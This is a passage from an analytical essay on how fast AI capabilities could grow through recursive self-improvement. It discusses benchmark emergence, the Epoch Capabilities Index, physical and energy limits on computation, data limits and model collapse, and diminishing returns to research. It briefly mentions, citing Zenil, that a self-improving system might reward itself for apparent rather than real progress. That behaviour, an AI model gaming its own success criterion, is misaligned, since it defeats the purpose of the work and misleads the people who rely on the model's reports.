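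The other dates are rougher. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had only informed guesses about the early programs. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, relied partly on conversations with people who write programs that play the computer game. DeepMind's StarCraft program also looks less impressive if it is limited to giving commands at human speed. The much shorter time for images comes from AI Impacts (2020).

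These results are evidence against a machine crossing the human range in a month, but weaker evidence than the 49 years suggest. A grandmaster differs from a beginner mainly in years of practice, while Yudkowsky was comparing brains. Programmers also wrote the early chess and Go programs by hand, for computers far less powerful than today's. A general system that learns could cross the range faster.

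*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) uses technical and scientific benchmarks to place groups of people on the same scale as language models. The average person scores 0.55, a domain expert 2.54 and a top performer, such as a Fields Medal mathematician, 4.53, so experts are only halfway between the average person and the top. The best models passed the average person in late 2022, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 2.81. That is a gain of about 0.8 a year. At that rate, going from average to top would take nearly five years. Progress has since been faster, so the actual time may be shorter, but it is still far longer than a month.

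Yudkowsky's point about brains can be reconciled with the slow crossings. The blog Slate Star Codex discusses Grace's suggestion that people differ largely because they carry different loads of harmful mutations. Two engines built to the same design can perform very differently if one has several broken parts. If people differ in the same way, the small difference between two human brains would be a poor guide to how much engineering work it takes to get from one level of performance to the other.

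### Sudden abilities in language models

In 2022, language models seemed to provide many small examples of discontinuity. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On several kinds of arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores then rose sharply in larger versions.

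Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied a year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten digits, a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and the test gives no credit unless all ten are right.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
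|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, but in the right column it appears to learn nothing for a long time and then master the task all at once. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the correct one, the sudden jump became a smooth rise. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one all-or-nothing and the other for multiple choice. They could also make ordinary image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

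Later work still found some of the leaps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even under graded scores. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task makes the leap appear in weaker models. They could sometimes use those models to predict whether a stronger model would have the ability, but only for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

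An all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the right one, because a proof with one false step is invalid and a program with one wrong character may not run. For someone who needs a working program, the right-hand column shows how useful the model is, however smoothly the left-hand column rises.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark can mislead in a similar way. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, points out that bad and terrible models both score near zero, while good and excellent ones both score near 100%, so a test can compare models only when they score in between. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, and takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. But the best models had few points left to gain because they were already answering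 most of the questions correctly. El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of progress up to 2025 as evidence that no takeoff has begun, but he calculated the curve from the growth of computing power and a scaling law, so it would be smooth whatever the models could do.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale to get around the limits of single tests. Epoch publishes this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because some models have scores on several tests, a statistical model can estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, even when two models have no test in common. The index is logarithmic, like chess ratings, so a straight line on it means exponential growth in a model's odds of success on a given task. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude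 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between two models' scores is meaningful.

Progress on this scale has become faster. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to early results on four measures, including the index, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, the same combination that Grace noticed in older technologies.

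Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so the data can't show whether the acceleration was a single event or is still going on. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch also warns that the other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

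In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, according to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points represent a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate, so AI Impacts' method would count this as a jump of about four months even if the two models had come out on the same day. A ten-year jump would require 140 points, seven times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Ten years is arguably too strict a standard for a field that moves this fast, but even a two-year jump would require 28 points.

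Part of the gain could be noise. Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, which can move older scores by a few points. This probably explains why Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 instead of 169. The three best models in Lee's figures scored 166, 164 and 162, so a lead of five points is larger than usual. That lead had gone by 17 November, when Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Two companies are less likely than one to reach the same level by a fluke. The new record looks like a big step in a trend that had already steepened in 2024, but it would take several more releases to show that the trend is steepening again.

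High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Smooth progress towards a threshold

Smooth progress in the past does not rule out a jump later, because steady gains in one respect may have no effect until something else crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane, for example, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no plane could fly that far nonstop until 1919, and by then planes were about four times as fast as liners. The record for the fastest crossing therefore jumped in a single flight, although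 planes had improved gradually over those sixteen years.

Long-range missiles made a jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, many times the speed of any aircraft that had made the crossing. Only planes reaching similar speeds first could have prevented this. Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump, although earlier crossing speeds showed no sign of it.

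AI research could have a similar threshold if a system that does nearly all the work still has to wait for people to do the rest. The index might rise at its usual pace while the system took over the last of the tasks people did, and research might then speed up abruptly. Researchers would get little warning of this from test scores, but they could see it coming by tracking which tasks still needed people.

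## How tightly do physics and information limit self-improvement?

Bostrom accepted that physical limits would eventually end the growth on his curve, but today's computers operate far below those limits. Shortages of electricity, chips, data and experimental results are likely to slow a takeoff long before the laws of physics stop it.

### The least energy a computation can use

The best-known physical limit applies to erasing information. When a computer clears a bit, it sets the bit to 0 whatever it held before, so nobody can recover the earlier value. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this always releases some heat, and that the minimum depends only on the temperature:

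energy per erased bit = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

Refrigerating the computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Each erasure at 3 kelvin releases a hundredth as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but even an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300, which cancels the saving exactly.

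Real chips use far more energy than this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical energy figures for CMOS chips, the ordinary silicon kind. The last column of the table shows how many times engineers would have to halve each figure to reach 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit | Halvings needed |
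|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million | 15 to 25 |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million | 28 |
| Reading a bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion | 31 |

Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, since moving it need not erase anything. But fetching a number from memory can take more energy than calculating with it.

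How far a whole chip is from Landauer's limit depends on how many bits each calculation erases. Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip in 2023, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit calculations per joule, so each one uses as much energy as 240 million erasures at the limit. But even a very efficient chip would switch about 500 to 50,000 transistors for each 16-bit calculation, if the estimates that Ho and colleagues give for 4-bit calculations are scaled up. If every switch erases one bit, the H100 uses 5,000 to 500,000 times the minimum energy, which leaves room for 12 to 19 doublings of efficiency. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace the doublings would take 33 to 51 years.

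Silicon chips will probably stop improving well before then. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably. A chip's wires also store charge, and the stored energy is lost as heat whenever a signal changes. The charge that a centimetre of wire stores at a given voltage barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Engineers could cut the loss in the wires about fiftyfold by lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts, but errors become harder to avoid as the voltage falls. Allowing for all this, Ho and colleagues estimate an even chance that improvement will end by the time chips are about 207 times as efficient as the H100, which is 7.7 doublings, or 21 years at the usual pace. Their uncertainty is wide enough to include a maximum of 40 or 1,000 times.

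Ho and colleagues' estimate assumes that chips keep discarding information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes the only known way around Landauer's limit, which is to compute reversibly, so that the inputs can always be reconstructed from the outputs. A program that replaces 3 and 5 with their sum, 8, loses information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. A reversible program would keep the 3 alongside the 8. With suitable circuits, such a computation has no known minimum energy requirement. Those circuits would require a thorough redesign of today's chips, so Ho and colleagues leave them out.

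None of this puts a limit near human ability. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Silicon may never match the brain's efficiency, but even if a machine needed a thousand times as much power as a brain, the data centre could run 50,000 copies of it.

### Ceilings and speed limits

Ord separates a ceiling, which is a level that ability can't exceed, from a limit on how quickly ability can rise. They have very different effects on a takeoff. Suppose that ability doubles every month at first and has a ceiling at a million times its starting level. In the standard equation for an S-shaped curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the room below the ceiling is gone:

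dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

Here A is ability and K is the ceiling. When ability has grown a thousandfold, the ceiling has slowed growth by only 0.1%. Ability reaches half the ceiling after about 20 months, or after 10 months if the ceiling is a thousand times lower. Misjudging the ceiling by a factor of a thousand therefore shifts the predicted date of the plateau by only 10 months, and barely changes the estimate of how fast the machine passed human level.

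A speed limit can hold growth to an exponential or linear path long before self-improvement nears any ceiling. Ord thinks the minimum generation time is a particularly likely source of such a limit.

Critics who point to physical limits are usually describing a maximum level of capability. To show that a takeoff would be slow, they would need to show either that this maximum is close to human level or that something slows improvement on the way there. Landauer's limit alone shows neither. It caps the number of bits a computer can erase per joule, so it limits the computer's speed only when the electricity supply is fixed.

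### Electricity, chips and bandwidth

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly than software. A one-gigawatt data centre could power about 1.4 million H100s, ignoring cooling. If a company wanted ten times as much computing within a year, chips improving at the usual pace would provide only about 1.3 times as much for the same electricity. The company would therefore need 7.7 times as much electricity, along with the extra chips, buildings and power lines. A takeoff that lasted decades could use nearly all the remaining improvement in silicon, while one that lasted a year would have to rely mostly on equipment already built or ordered.

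The limit on chips' energy efficiency also limits how much computation money can buy, though so far chips have cost much more than the power to run them. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 sold for $30,000 in August 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became ten times cheaper, the two costs would be equal. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity pays for about 5 × 10¹⁹ calculations on an H100, and about 10²² on the best silicon chip they consider likely. Even if chips were free, a dollar couldn't buy more than that unless electricity became cheaper.

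Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, is far more restrictive than Landauer's limit. If the data centre spent its entire gigawatt on reading bits from main memory, it could read about 2 × 10²⁰ a second. At Landauer's limit, the same power could erase nearly two billion times as many. Designers can reduce memory traffic by keeping data close to where the chip needs it, so an AI system that redesigned its own software might cut this traffic substantially without new hardware.

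Distance between chips adds a delay that money can't remove. Light travels about 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100 chip's clock, so it needs more than 6,000 ticks to cross a data centre a kilometre wide. This delay matters because training consists of a long series of small updates, and the chips must combine their results before the next update begins. If a training run needed a million updates and each took at least a second, the run would last at least eleven and a half days, however many chips the company bought. A better training method might reduce the number of updates needed.

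### Turning a power limit into a limit on growth

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari use limits like these to calculate an upper bound on how fast ability can grow. They write the bound as a product:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

Here I is the system's ability, and φ(t) is the rate of improvement its equipment can support at time t. The other factor, Φ(I), allows for the possibility that a more capable system gets more out of the same equipment.

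To find φ, they calculate how many bits a second the available power could erase, how many the data connections can carry, and how many the memory can supply. They multiply the smallest of the three by σ, the most ability that processing one bit can add. Suppose a one-gigawatt site delivers 90% of its power to the computing halls, cooling takes a fifth of this, and half of the remainder does useful switching. That leaves 360 megawatts, enough for 1.3 × 10²⁹ erasures a second. If the memory supplies only 10²⁰ bits a second, memory sets the bound.

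Their main theorem on physical limits shows that ability can't become infinite at a finite date if two conditions hold. First, the equipment must support only a finite amount of improvement in any finite time, which a cap on power guarantees. Second, Φ must grow slowly enough, in practice no faster than roughly in proportion to ability.

Whether the bound rules out a singularity depends mostly on the condition on Φ. Suppose that φ stays constant because nobody adds chips or power, and that growth is as fast as the bound permits. Setting Φ to 1, I or I² then gives a feedback exponent of 0, 1 or 2, and with an exponent of 2 ability still becomes infinite, even though the power supply is fixed. Jafari and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the paper, where they give a condition under which better algorithms alone would produce a singularity "even with frozen resources".

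The theorem also assumes that σ stays fixed, so each processed bit can add only a limited amount of ability. Better algorithms could raise σ, and self-improvement is supposed to find them. Using the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion therefore requires first showing that algorithms can't improve too quickly, which the two sides dispute.

The paper's scale for measuring ability creates a further problem. The paper divides a system's error on a set of tests by the lowest error that any system could achieve, and counts one unit of ability each time this ratio falls by a factor of about 2.7. A system that starts with four times the minimum error can therefore gain at most about 1.4 units. If the minimum is correct, ability on this scale can't become infinite, whatever happens to the power supply.

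The framework is more useful for comparing rates of growth. If a company's spending grew by 40% a year while the available electricity grew by 10%, electricity would rise by only about 22% each time spending doubled. Extra money would then speed up progress less and less, unless it went into something other than power. Jafari and colleagues also suggest that operators could deliberately lower φ by capping power or slowing jobs if growth became dangerous. Such limits could slow a takeoff but would not show that one was impossible.

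### Prediction needs data

Benthall bases his reply to Bostrom on the point that a machine with unlimited electricity would still have to learn about the world. He argues that getting better at anything, including self-improvement, partly means making better predictions, and that a machine can't improve its predictions very far just by modifying itself.

He models prediction with Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise the probability of a hypothesis when data arrive. In this model, a machine can improve in four ways. It can calculate the answer more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect. It can calculate faster, but only up to the speed of its hardware. It can start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data. Finally, it can collect more informative data, but this requires interacting with something outside itself.

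More intelligence can't always substitute for more data. Suppose a machine considers a coin equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 60% of the time. After six heads in ten tosses, the correct probability that the coin is biased is 55%, and a computer a billion times faster would get the same answer. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds of bias would be more than 500 million to one.

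On harder problems, even data brings diminishing returns. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* cites results in which the avoidable error can't fall faster than N^(−r), where N is the number of examples and r depends on the problem. Halving that error takes four times as many examples when r = ½ and about a thousand times as many when r = 0.1. These are worst cases for broad classes of problem, and a learner that knows something about a problem's structure can do much better.

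Benthall establishes that a closed machine with no new data eventually stops improving its predictions. He rightly calls his case "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, because he doesn't estimate how far current systems fall short of perfect calculation, and the gap could be large. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to train a language model, which suggests that machines could learn much more from the data they already have.

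Benthall also treats prior beliefs more strictly than AI research requires. The design of a neural network acts as a kind of prior, because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Developers regularly improve these designs by testing them, and an AI system could do the same. It would need data from the tests, as Benthall says, but it could produce them on its own computers.

Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner would face intractable problems in chaotic systems and in predicting other agents. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely adds only ten days to the forecast. An AI system that planned decades ahead would run into the same difficulty in politics or economics. It could still have a decisive advantage over people, since it would only have to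 predict better than they do. For example, an army would benefit from forecasting the weather ten days further ahead than its enemy, even though the forecast would eventually fail.

### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

The AI researcher François Chollet makes a broader objection in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to the summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that "intelligence is situational". In his view, a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and most human ability lies outside the brain, in civilization. He argues that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does.

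If this is right, a better brain in the same surroundings may achieve little. A brilliant physicist born 20,000 years ago would have had no mathematics to learn, no instruments and nobody to discuss physics with. An AI system that doubled the quality of its own thinking might likewise still have to wait for the same laboratories and data.

Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that self-improvement was only one part of the more general question of how much ability a system gains from more resources and more work on its design. Go programs had just improved very quickly without rewriting themselves. Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the environment, and Yudkowsky answered that this was "a good description of a human".

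Both have a point. People did transform their environment, but over thousands of years, with each generation relying on what earlier ones had built. An AI system would start with that inheritance. It could read what civilization has written, use its tools and work with thousands of copies of itself. Chollet's argument therefore gives little reason to expect AI to stop near human level. It gives a better reason to expect a limit on how fast AI improves, because improving the environment means building and measuring things, which takes time.

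Go also shows why the limit varies so much between fields. A Go program's entire environment is a board and a set of rules, so a computer can simulate it thousands of times faster than people can play, but nobody can speed up a hospital or a coral reef this way.

### Models that learn from their own output

If outside data are scarce, a language model might generate its own. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) gives a simple reason why this can't be enough. Suppose developers train a new model to imitate an old model's text. The new model's average error on this text has two parts. The first is the unpredictability of the old model's text, which the new model can't change. The second measures how much the new model differs from the old one, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The new model therefore does best by copying the old one exactly, so it needs some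 other standard of success to surpass the old one.

In practice the copy is also slightly worse, because developers train it on a finite sample. If a rare phrase is missing from the sample, the next model never learns it. Zenil measures diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. In his simplified model, each generation reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N outputs, and diversity falls on average by a fraction 1/N each time. Half the diversity is gone after 69 generations with samples of 100, or about 693,000 generations with samples of a million. This gradual loss is a form of model collapse, in which models trained on each other's output degrade.

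*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats model collapse as a separate obstacle, which would affect even a system that understood its own workings perfectly. But a small amount of outside data can prevent it. In an early version of his argument, Zenil held that a model must degenerate as the share of outside data in its training falls towards zero. His revised calculation shows that the total over all generations matters more than the final share. If outside data make up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, the share tends to zero but the initial error still disappears, with only 1% left after 99 updates. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, they shrink too quickly, and half of the initial error never disappears.

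Outside information also doesn't have to be text that people wrote. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who has won. A model can write thousands of proofs, most of them faulty, and train on the few that a proof checker accepts. Zenil doesn't regard these as exceptions to his result, since in each case something other than the model determines which outputs are good.

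Such a model can learn a great deal without new facts about the world. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no calculation can extract more information about the world than the data contain. But data can contain an answer that nobody has worked out. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, but finding them may take years of computing. Much of mathematics and programming is like this, so the theorem places no obvious limit on how good an isolated machine could become at them.

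Zenil argues that self-improvement is harder when the standard of success itself has to improve. The rules of chess define what counts as winning, but a system meant to become better at everything would have to judge new kinds of work, and might start rewarding itself for things that only looked like progress. Zenil proposes that future systems search for short programs that explain their data, and test those programs independently. His results show that imitation alone isn't enough, but they don't show that this method is necessary.

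### Waiting for experiments

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and degrades where it can't. Models improved more when the checks were more reliable, with formal proof checkers producing the largest gains and models' judgments of their own work the smallest. In one study the survey describes, nine language models revised their own translations of literary texts, and the revisions improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original. A model can detect whether a sentence reads well, but when it checks a translation for accuracy, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

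Models that revise their answers without outside help also tend to stop improving after a few rounds, according to Chen and colleagues' survey, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*. However, the survey could cover the most advanced work inside AI companies only where the companies chose to publish it.

Progress can be very fast where reliable checks exist. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, and a computer verified some of the proofs. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only rearrange what people have already written. They are also what one would expect from Zenil's argument, because proof is the clearest example of an outside check that requires almost no resources.

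Experiments with physical objects are slower and riskier than experiments with software. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that rewrite their own code with robots that learn from practice. If a program's change to its code fails, its developers can restore the old version and try again, often with many copies at once. A robot needs time for each attempt, and somebody may have to put the objects back. Its gripper wears out, and restoring its old software doesn't repair an object it dropped. Its sensors can also register a failed grasp as a success, so that it practises the wrong movement. Luo and colleagues found robots that improved their behaviour and some that improved how they learned, but no physical study that had yet isolated gains from a recursive loop.

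Some experiments can be repeated much faster than others. A program that takes a minute to test a change can run 1,440 tests a day, one after another. A biologist who needs a month to grow and measure cells can complete only twelve rounds a year. With a thousand laboratories, she could run 12,000 experiments in that time, but she would still have only twelve chances to use the results of one round to plan the next.

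Faster thinking saves only the time people spend thinking. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, six of them for trials in patients. If AI did all the other work instantly, the drug would still take six years, so progress would be less than twice as fast. An AI system could save more time by choosing more informative trials or replacing some with simulations. But a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge used to build it, and for a new drug, that knowledge often has to come from the trial itself.

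AI research falls between these extremes. A computer can test a piece of code within seconds, but testing a new training method requires training a model with it. These experiments compete for scarce chips, but they run entirely in data centres and need no patients or growing cells, which makes AI research one of the likelier places for a rapid takeoff to start. The resulting systems might be far ahead of people in mathematics and software while medicine and engineering advanced only as fast as their experiments allowed.

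### From the nearest ceiling to the most remote

Ord lists six ceilings at which an intelligence explosion could level off. The table orders them roughly from nearest to farthest, though a particular system might reach them in a different order.

| Ceiling | Why ability might stop there | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting system | The first AI to improve itself has flaws that it can't repair | Starting again from another design |
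| Training data | Much useful knowledge has never been written down | Experiments, sensors and records of work |
| The type of algorithm | Even the best neural network may use its computing power poorly | A different kind of algorithm |
| The type of hardware | Even the best silicon chip is far from the physical limits | Reversible or other new hardware |
| Available resources | The solar system has only one star | Expansion to other stars |
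| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner still needs experiments and can't predict chaos | Nothing |

The most remote physical limits have little bearing on how a takeoff would begin. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but reaching them would be slow. If a civilization spread in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it occupied would grow with the cube of time. After the first thousand years, that volume would take another 260 years to double, and each later doubling would take longer.

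Ord warns that people often assume an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, and picture the result as a perfectly rational machine that knows nearly everything. An explosion that stopped at a lower limit would produce something much less capable, though possibly still far beyond human level. Explosions that began with different systems could also end at different levels.

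If a takeoff met several of these ceilings in turn, ability would rise in steps. It might level off once a system had learned all it could from existing data, then rise again when laboratories supplied more. The steepness of the next rise would depend on what had accumulated during the pause. A new type of algorithm could have very sudden effects if it arrived during a large hardware overhang. New experimental data would produce a gentler rise, because the data would arrive only as fast as people could collect them.

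## Does each improvement make the next one harder to find?

Bostrom's equation divides optimization power by recalcitrance, but in 2014 nobody had measured the recalcitrance of AI. Economists have since tried to measure something close to it by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. Most of their estimates lie near the value that separates an accelerating takeoff from one that slows down, and the data are too poor to show which side of that value AI research is on.

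### Diminishing returns in other fields

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator. By the 2000s, the same sum produced less than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

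Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever works on it. Machines may remember more and learn faster than people, but earlier researchers would already have found the easier ideas. Even a slight rise in difficulty would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad makes a similar reply to Chalmers, who assumed that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, who differed only a little from an average person in design ability, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but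 much worse at designing computers.

Moore's law matters most for Bostrom because his curve relied on it. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at a steady pace rose eighteenfold. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising, and that Bostrom's model would therefore not produce even exponential growth. The chip figures alone don't support this. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling took more work than the last but added twice as many transistors. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. If improvement is measured in transistors, recalcitrance fell more than a hundred thousandfold.

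Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on another of his arguments, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. However, the linear gains in chess and Go are exponential when measured by the odds of winning. A self-improving system also needs only to get more research done, whether or not its intelligence doubles on any particular scale.

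Thorstad's warning about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because one slow step can hold back a whole process, as clinical trials do in drug development. Self-improvement can therefore be rapid only if no important step stays slow.

Philosophers who reply to him mostly defend a more modest claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could still change AI models' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought co-wrote, argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than the strong one and nearly as worrying.

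Thorstad leaves room for this reply. He disputes growth by many orders of magnitude, but allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. How far self-improvement could go depends on how quickly the difficulty of finding improvements rises, compared with how much extra research better AI can supply.

### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

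Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make this comparison with a simple model. They suppose that AI systems can do every part of AI research, from choosing the questions to testing the results. They also hold the number of chips fixed, so all progress has to come from software, which includes training methods, data and the tools around an AI model. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after such systems appear, their owners could run enough of them to outnumber leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. Progress would therefore be much faster at first, and they use the model to examine whether it would then keep accelerating.

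As in Jones's model of research, more efficient software adds AI researchers, but improvements get harder to find. The returns to research, r, measure the balance between these two effects as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose a field has used 1,000 researcher-years so far, and another 1,000 make its software four times as efficient. Efficiency has doubled twice while total research has doubled once, so r is 2. Doubling the total again will take 2,000 researcher-years, twice as many as last time, but the chips can now run four times as many researchers, so the work takes half as long. If the second 1,000 researcher-years had made the software only 1.4 times as efficient, r would be about ½, and the next doubling of the total would take about 1.4 times as long as the last.

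The feedback exponent follows from two equations. Let A be software efficiency and E the total research effort so far, and choose units in which both start at 1. By the definition of r,

A = E^r

With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so effort accumulates at the rate

dE/dt = k × A

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

dA/dt = r × E^(r−1) × k × A = r × k × A^(2 − 1/r)

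because E^(r−1) is the same as A^(1 − 1/r). So p = 2 − 1/r, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. This is the simplest case, in which researchers never duplicate each other's work. Duplication moves p closer to 1 but never across it, so the threshold stays at r = 1.

The formula also shows how much the two readings of Moore's law differ. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while effort doubled just over four times. That gives an r of about 5 and a p of about 1.8, not far below the p of 2 for Bostrom's curve. Chip progress didn't become explosive because people and factories made the chips, and a better chip couldn't build its own successor.

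With this exponent, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.89 at r = 1.2, so the doublings speed up, and about 1.19 at r = 0.8, so they slow down. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months to an 8-fold gain | Months to a thousandfold gain | Months to a millionfold gain | Months to infinity |
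|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 3.6 | 25 | 164 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | never |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 13 | 23 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the wait for a millionfold gain from nearly fourteen years to about eight months, but an eightfold gain takes about three months in both cases. The early part of a takeoff therefore depends much more on how long the first doubling takes than on whether r is above 1. Even at r = 0.8, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about two years, so diminishing returns strong enough to rule out an explosion could still allow a very fast takeoff.

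The last column describes only the equation, which leaves out the generation times that Ord showed are decisive for a singularity. Eth and Davidson see two major obstacles: training time and a fixed stock of chips, which limits how many experiments can run at once. They think more efficient algorithms could ease both.

### Estimates of r

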